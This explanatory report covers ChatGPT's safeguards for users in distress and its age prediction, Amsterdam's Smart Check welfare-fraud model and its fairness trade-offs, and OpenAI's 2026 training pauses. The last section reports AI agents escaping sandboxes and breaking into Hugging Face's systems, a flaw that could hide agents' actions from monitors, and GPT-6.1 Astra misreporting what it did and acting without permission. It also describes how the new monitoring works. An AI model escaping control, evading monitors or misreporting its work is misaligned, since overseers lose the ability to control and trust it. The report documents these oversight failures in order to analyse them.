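OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with support. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to users in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's actual answers or advising on the approach. The company also wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, which it used to train and evaluate the model.

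OpenAI measured the results in three ways. Another model graded answers to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each subject. Clinicians compared the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how much less often the new model's answers fell short in actual use.

| Subject | Acceptable answers, automated grading | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Fewer shortcomings in actual use |
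|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% before, 92% after | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% before, 91% after | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% before, 97% after | 42% | about 80% |

All these figures are OpenAI's own, and the automated ones probably overstate the improvement. In the first row, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, or by almost 90%, while clinicians found a reduction of only 39%, even though their baseline was an older model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. The earlier version was therefore bound to score poorly. The automated grader also applied OpenAI's policies, whereas the clinicians could use their own judgement.

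Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71–77% of cases, so for roughly a quarter of the answers, whether the model failed depends on which clinician judges it. Training the model further cannot settle that disagreement, though it can reduce the failures that every clinician would recognise.

OpenAI built a separate set of hard cases for long conversations and estimates that its latest models were over 95% reliable on them. On another test, which used requests for self-harm instructions, the share of acceptable answers rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. OpenAI chose these cases for their difficulty, so the remaining 11% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

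### Routing and break reminders

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This is a fallback like Claude Fable 5's, but the replacement model is meant to be more careful rather than less capable. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently.

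OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that by October, after the retraining, the company was sending some of these conversations to the faster GPT-5 Instant instead. The overview gives no figure for how much distress the router detects or how much the switch helps. If the router mistakes distress for ordinary conversation, the user stays with the original model.

Break reminders are triggered by the length of a session, so they need no judgement about the user's state. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced a message that asks whether this is a good time for a break, with a button to keep chatting. The post reports no effect on how long people stay or how they feel. Under Guide 51, such a reminder would count as information for users, the weakest kind of measure, and a person who feels they have nobody else to talk to has an obvious reason to keep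 chatting. Fang and colleagues could not show that long use causes harm, so it is also uncertain how much a break would help.

### Notes that carry over between conversations

A user can reveal suicidal intent in one conversation and ask a seemingly innocent question in another. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries to connect the two. A model trained for safety work writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It can then withhold details it would normally give, or steer the user towards help.

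In OpenAI's tests, this update and related training improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI gives no starting scores, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different risks.

OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal when they had been describing a friend, or miss a real warning. In ordinary conversations, users preferred answers with and without the notes about equally, so the effect on quality seems small. The effect on privacy is harder to measure, because the notes record some of the most sensitive things a person can tell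 a chatbot.

### Alerting a parent or a friend

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, with the teenager's permission, and then set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as memory. If automated systems and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may notify the parent. Parents cannot normally read the conversations.

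OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extends these alerts to adults. The process has four steps:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this within an hour.
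4. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in. It gives the general reason but no quotations from the conversation.

The announcement gives no figures for how many people have signed up, how many alerts were justified, or how many crises the monitoring missed. Warning users before alerting their contact respects their autonomy, but it may lead those who fear the alert to stop talking or remove the contact. The feature works only for people who set it up beforehand, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

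Extending human review to everyone would also be difficult. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.35 million users a week that OpenAI estimates, the work would take about 2,800 full-time staff. Like Waymo's remote assistance, human review can operate with a small staff only while few people need it at once.

### How age prediction works

Some protections apply only to teenagers, and those who give their real age when they sign up receive them automatically. For everyone else, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses how old the account is, when the person is active, how their use changes over time, and the age they stated. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the person discusses.

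ChatGPT reduces graphic violence and content about extreme dieting for accounts that the system classes as under 18, and it does not allow them romantic or sexual role play. Since August 2026, OpenAI has also moved these accounts to a separate version, which its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes as built for learning. When the age classification is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage protections.

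An adult whom the system misclassifies as a minor can send a live selfie or an identity document to the verification company Persona. Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Some adults object to supplying more personal data to correct a mistake they didn't make, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

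### Choosing the age threshold

Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and 800 million adults, and the system assesses all of them. In the table, only the 12% error rate comes from a report, and the others are invented.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12 million (12%) | 5 million (5%) |
| Adults given teenage restrictions | 40 million (5%) | 120 million (15%) |
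| Restricted accounts that belong to adults | 31% | 56% |

Setting B protects 7 million more minors and restricts 80 million more adults, or about 11 adults for each extra minor. It is the better choice if leaving a minor unprotected does more than about 11 times as much harm as restricting an adult. The real numbers would differ, partly because many teenagers state their age honestly, so their protection doesn't depend on the prediction.

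Adults can remove the restriction, but they give up some privacy to do so. If nine in ten of the restricted adults under Setting B verified their age, only 12 million would remain restricted, but 108 million people would have given a selfie or an identity document to a third party. OpenAI could avoid guessing by checking everyone's age, but it would then collect such evidence from hundreds of millions of people it had never misjudged. However accurate the model is, someone still has to decide how much adult freedom and privacy to give up for each protected child.

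The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult also depends on what ChatGPT allows adults to do. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" with erotic conversations, which its advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed in January 2026. Members argued that it could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would find a way to use it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had defended the plan by writing that the company was not the "elected moral police of the world". In March, OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely but did not cancel it.

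### An independent test of the teenage version

The non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version appeared. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports the results for the non-profit's Youth AI Safety Institute.

Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts with strong hints that they were teenagers, such as questions about middle-school homework. Age prediction never moved the accounts to the teenage version. A week of staged use gives the system little history, so it might do better on a real teenager's account. But the testers also said repeatedly that they were 13, and ChatGPT mentioned that age in a reply while the account was still classed as an adult's. The stated age was in the conversation, so it seems engineers could fix this failure.

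Parental alerts were also unreliable. Testers posing as teenagers in crisis talked for up to an hour on new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. They received four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but the testers saw failures well after that period.

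The answers improved in some ways and got worse in others. The teenage version refused sexual role play and more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But among answers that clinical reviewers thought should include a crisis resource, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The hotline drop could easily be due to chance if each percentage came from 100 answers, but not if each came from 1,000.

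These results do not directly contradict OpenAI's, because the company's graders check whether an answer breaks its policies, and an answer can pass that check without naming a hotline. OpenAI's rules also prohibit the version for teenagers from encouraging emotional dependence. Yet when a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied that she didn't have to stop.

Common Sense campaigns for children's safety online and wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. Its testers were also acting, so the study cannot show how often real teenagers go without help. It does show that the absence of an alert isn't evidence that a child is well. Robbie Torney of Common Sense told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents would have no way of noticing how little had changed. Parents who rely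 on the alerts may watch their children less closely than parents who never had them.

### The lawsuits

OpenAI faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025, according to Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026). By October 2026 there were at least a dozen, according to Fowler. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fueled users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide. A California court has grouped several of the cases in one proceeding.

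OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would respond with care and respect for the people involved. It asked the public to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant facts. The company has acknowledged that its systems sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations, but this does not establish what happened in any particular case. More than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so some would come to harm even if every answer were good. A court would therefore have to examine what ChatGPT told each person and what else was happening in their life.

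### What the product cannot do

ChatGPT cannot verify a user's condition. A novelist writing a despairing character and a person in despair may type the same words, and someone in danger may insist that they are fine. OpenAI can refer a user to a doctor or a friend, who can check on them in person, but a referral helps only if someone answers the phone, a clinic has an appointment, or the friend knows what to do. Sometimes the parent who would receive an alert is part of the problem. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although it might report a user who posed an imminent threat to someone else.

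Commercial pressure can also work against the safeguards. OpenAI says it doesn't judge ChatGPT by how long people use it, and that less time often means the product worked. In the same post, the company says it tracks whether people return and hopes satisfied users will subscribe. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. If success is measured by return visits, a lonely person who comes back every evening counts as a success, whether or not the habit is good for them.

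If OpenAI makes ChatGPT less willing to act as a companion, some users can move to chatbots designed for companionship. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with these chatbots as with assistants like ChatGPT. Because switching is easy, there is a case for rules that bind every provider.

Fortune (2025) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors. Some states have gone further by passing laws. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 followed in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, which probably includes ChatGPT.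 It lets people injured by a violation sue the operator. It also requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, but only for users the operator knows to be minors, so a 13-year-old whom the system takes for an adult may never get one.

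## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and conflicting measures of fairness

OpenAI has to weigh mistakes about teenagers against mistakes about adults. A city that uses a model to choose which welfare applicants to investigate also has to consider that the model may make more mistakes about some groups than others, and that there are several ways to measure the difference.

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud, called Smart Check. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of it in June 2025. Their main story also appears as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the reporters tested the model. The project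 had trouble with its data and with measures of fairness that conflicted mathematically. A council representing welfare clients also objected to scoring applicants at all.

### How Smart Check selected applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Smart Check, the city's model, was meant to choose which applications to investigate in place of the caseworker, sending fewer people to investigators and finding problems in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people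 out of debt, because applicants who receive too much have to pay it back.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution from each characteristic and adds them up to produce a score. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including past benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

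*Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one employee checked whether a flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the decision, so a flag did not lead directly to a refusal. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias.

An explainable model makes it easier to see why one person got a high score, but it does not show whether the scores are fair to a group. To check that, the city had to compare the model's flags with investigators' findings separately for each group.

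### The first model's bias and the attempt to remove it

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked whom its caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which few organisations do before they introduce a model.

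Leaving out nationality had not prevented bias. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) lists the use of sensitive information, such as age or gender, as a common cause of bias, but other characteristics can act as proxies for those left out. For instance, recent migrants might have an unusual address history.

The city's staff responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse.

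Suppose the data contain 100 cases from each group, and 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western cases deserved investigation. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to have about 50 cases that deserved investigation. Characteristics that merely indicate nationality are then less useful to the model, because nationality no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data.

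On the test data, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the change made this worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

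### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias came back in the opposite direction.

| Who selected applications | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, tested in 2022 | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost double | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, same test | About equal | Not corrected |
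| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased and the chance of finding a problem hardly changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

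The pilot's design may explain part of the disagreement. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city had nothing to compare it with over the same months. In the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If caseworkers made no parallel selection, nobody can be sure whether they would have done better or worse with those applicants.

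The pilot may also have been too small to show whether the model was biased. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women against 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would produce a relative gap at least as large only about once in 200. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of people wrongly flagged as well as the percentage gap.

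The reporters' evidence has a weakness too. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to the city and received totals for each group. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and their findings largely matched the city's internal reports.

### What better data might have fixed

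A model trained on past investigations learns whom caseworkers suspected and what they concluded. If caseworkers judged migrants' paperwork more harshly, the model would have learned to do the same. The city admitted that whether a case had deserved investigation was open to interpretation. It could have asked two people to judge each file separately, without seeing the applicant's name or nationality, and discarded the cases on which they disagreed.

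Suspicious cases were also greatly overrepresented in the training data. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation by the city's label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% probability of deserving investigation when half the training cases did. If only 7% of applicants deserved investigation, someone with the same characteristics would have a probability of about 9%. A threshold that looks sensible in training would then flag far too many people. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to correct by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

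The best remedy for unrepresentative data would be to investigate a random sample of applicants, including people whom no caseworker suspected. This would show how often each group's applications contain serious errors. But if 7% of applications deserve investigation, a random sample of 1,000 would subject about 930 people to the kind of unnecessary investigation that the city wanted to reduce.

### Four measures of the same model

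Even with perfect data, the city would have had to choose what to equalise. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first model. In the table, "innocent" means the application did not deserve investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged people who were innocent (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
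| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of innocent people flagged (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. Equalising that rate can also be defended, because otherwise a flag is more likely to be wrong for some groups than for others, which could itself count as unequal treatment.

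The city's measure is also easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people who are flagged. If the model wrongly flags 10% of everyone in each of two groups, and 20% of the first and 40% of the second deserve investigation, the city's measure is equal for both. But an innocent person has a 12.5% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 16.7% chance in the second, because innocent people make up a smaller share of the second group.

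### Why the measures conflict

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why no adjustment could have made all these measures equal. It considers three conditions: a given score implies the same probability of the predicted outcome in every group, people who truly have that outcome get the same average score in every group, and so do people who don't. It proves that all three can hold only if the groups have the same true rate of the outcome or the model predicts perfectly.

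Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes-or-no flags in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about predicting whether offenders will reoffend. It rests on an identity that holds for any group:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of innocent people whom the model flags.
- ***p*** is the share of the group that truly deserves investigation.
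- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who deserve investigation. The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people deserving investigation whom the model misses.

The identity follows from counting correct and wrong flags. The model correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the innocent share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

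Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of the model's flags are correct and the model misses 30% of the cases it should find. The groups differ only in *p*, the proportion of such cases, which is 0.2 in one group and 0.4 in the other.

| | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who deserve investigation | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 140 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 93 | 187 |
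| Innocent people | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 11.7% | 31.1% |

An innocent person in the second group is more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation as one in the first, even though the model is equally reliable and thorough in both groups. Amsterdam's measure would also differ between the groups, at 9.3% and 18.7%.

The city could lower the second group's false positive rate to 11.7%, but one of the other measures would have to change. If 60% of the flags in that group were still correct, the model could find only about 26% of the group's cases instead of 70%. If it still found 70%, its flags in that group would have to be correct 80% of the time, compared with 60% in the first group.

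In the real results, the four measures imply that the city's label marked about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases as deserving investigation. Rates this high suggest that the figures come from the training data or something like it. At these rates, the first factor in the identity, *p*/(1 − *p*), is 1.67 times as large for non-Dutch people as for Dutch people. The false positive rate was 1.70 times as high for non-Dutch people, so the difference in recorded rates accounts for nearly all of the gap. The other two factors almost cancel out.

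But those rates depend on caseworkers' judgments about who deserved investigation. If caseworkers were too quick to judge that non-Dutch applicants did, the true rates may be closer together, and the fairness measures would conflict less. The conflict is mathematically unavoidable only if the true rates differ, and the city's data could not reliably show how much they did.

### How far approximate fairness helps

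A city can often achieve approximate fairness on several measures, and it doesn't need exact equality. Suppose the true rates in two groups are 20% and 25%. If 60% of flags are correct and the model misses 30% of cases in both groups, the false positive rates are 11.7% and 15.6%. Now suppose the other two measures differ by five percentage points each, with 57.5% of flags correct in the first group and 62.5% in the second, and 27.5% and 32.5% of cases missed. The false positive rates become 13.4% and 13.5%, a result many people would accept as fair.

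When the true rates are 20% and 40%, the same allowances leave false positive rates of 13.4% and 27.0%. Approximate fairness is therefore most useful when the groups are already similar.

A more accurate model also eases the conflict between fairness measures. The theorems only rule out making all the measures equal across groups, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in comparing the conflict to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If 90% of flags were correct in both the group with a 20% rate and the group with a 40% rate, and the model missed only 10% of cases in each, the false positive rates would be 2.5% and 6.7%. But more accurate predictions would probably require more information about applicants, and the client council already thought the city was using too much.

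In Amsterdam, the true rates among all applicants are probably far lower than in the training data. Suppose they were 5% in one group and 7% in another. If 60% of the model's flags were correct and it missed 30% of cases, it would flag about 2.5% of innocent people in the first group and 3.5% in the second. The gap is only one percentage point, but innocent people in the second group would be 43% more likely to be flagged. The city described its gaps as ratios, which makes small differences look large. Officials would have to decide which comparison matters and how large a gap they could justify.

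Approximate fairness between any one pair of groups was probably mathematically possible for Smart Check. It is harder to achieve for nationality, sex, age and parenthood together, and for every combination of them, because narrowing one gap can widen another. A model must also stay within the chosen tolerance from one year's applications to the next, and Smart Check's bias changed direction within about a year of the first test.

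### Whether to score applicants at all

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. After hearing its objections, they used fewer variables and removed age. In March 2022, the council advised the city to abandon the plan. It estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and considered it disproportionate to process every applicant's personal data to find them. It also objected to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

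The consultation improved the model but did not resolve the main objection, that the city should not treat applicants as suspects. A fairer score would not answer that objection, and added protections may not either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of other benefit recipients in which offering a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

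Amnesty International (2023) argued that experience shows it is practically impossible to develop algorithms free of bias. The city found in its analysis that caseworkers' selection was biased against women and Dutch nationals, so if bias is a reason to reject Smart Check, it is also a reason to distrust the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the model also meant choosing to return to selection by caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

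One concern about using a model is that it applies the same bias to every application, and officials can use its score to avoid explaining themselves. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients, feared that staff would hide behind "digital walls". But the city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them. It has since promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, officials wrote that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The draft does not mention a similar check on whom caseworkers choose to investigate.

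Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, although the project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the official reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No selection method could meet that standard, including the one the city went back to. His decision is easier to defend on the grounds that the model had shown no clear benefit that would justify the risk to applicants.

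### Who can settle the dispute

Data scientists can calculate the trade-offs of each measure of fairness, but nobody elected them to decide who should be worse off. The welfare department knows the work best, but it also wants the savings, which it had projected at €2.4 million a year. The EU AI Act requires that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable, but this does not settle who should make that decision.

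Within the law, the elected city council has the best claim to decide whether Amsterdam should score applicants. It answers to both the taxpayers who fund welfare and the people who receive it, and voters can replace its members. The council should also choose the measure of fairness and the largest acceptable gap between groups on that measure, because both choices determine who faces needless investigations.

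A vote of this kind is most useful before development starts. Council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, when the city had been working on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it. The council endorsed the decision to stop in April 2024, after the city had spent an estimated €535,000. An earlier debate could have considered other uses for the money. IJmker and a colleague had discussed hiring more people to contact residents personally, and de Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

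A council majority should not have the last word on everything. About 35,000 residents receive welfare, and other voters may care little about how the city treats them, so courts must be able to enforce the law against discrimination even when a policy is popular. Some of the dispute is also a matter for the national parliament, because local votes cannot change national welfare law, which a city spokesperson said creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish people.

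Welfare recipients need a say early enough to affect the decision, even without a veto. On 12 December 2023, about two weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, according to the City of Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). Under rules published by the City of Amsterdam (2025) for what appears to be the council's successor, the executive appoints new members and chooses half of the committee that nominates them. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join.

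## OpenAI's halted training and the decision that a risk is acceptable

Amsterdam's council had the authority to reject the city's fraud model, even though it heard of the plan late. But OpenAI itself, rather than an elected body, decides whether to continue training a model, and a wrong decision can harm people who have never used its products.

OpenAI had to decide whether a risk was acceptable several times in 2026. In July, agents it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a grader scores the model's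 attempts) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, partly because its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Eight days later, it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in internal tests.

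OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it first tested its security, made the necessary fixes, and improved its systems for monitoring and shutdown. OpenAI set these conditions itself and judged that it had met them.

### What engineering changed

Models in training are harder to trust than released ones because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes, they may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI therefore relies most on isolation at this stage. It now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. Each task runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and further barriers cut the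 whole cluster off from the internet.

Removing the connection comes closer to Guide 51's preferred step than filtering it. But the separation depends on software, which has flaws. When OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out, the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that take more skill to exploit.

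The second change was to monitoring, which before July did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Now probes like those that screen Fable 5's conversations check every token and pass suspicious cases to larger systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to stop, whereas a tired Claude Code user can approve an action at a prompt without checking it properly.

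By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). When people have to make the decision, deciding takes longer than stopping the output. If an alert and its review each take the full half hour, the 35 seconds are about 1% of the total.

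When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new monitors, the monitors raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, the monitors flagged the real breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The September result is stronger evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had designed the new system with the July attack in mind. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, so extending it to every run is expensive.

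The company also reduced its models' standing privileges, which are permissions they hold whether or not their current task requires them. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. During training, it tries to discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in their graders or tools.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

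Monitoring also becomes less useful if a model's written reasoning stops showing what the model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

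GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case from the escape in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become less honest than GPT-6 Astra with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the interview and calls the decision good news on balance. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base. In November it still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

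OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product, so a company has commercial reasons to hold it back. Those reasons are weaker when customers like a model and the danger is to other people, so a case of that kind would be a better test of OpenAI's restraint.

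### What a safety case is

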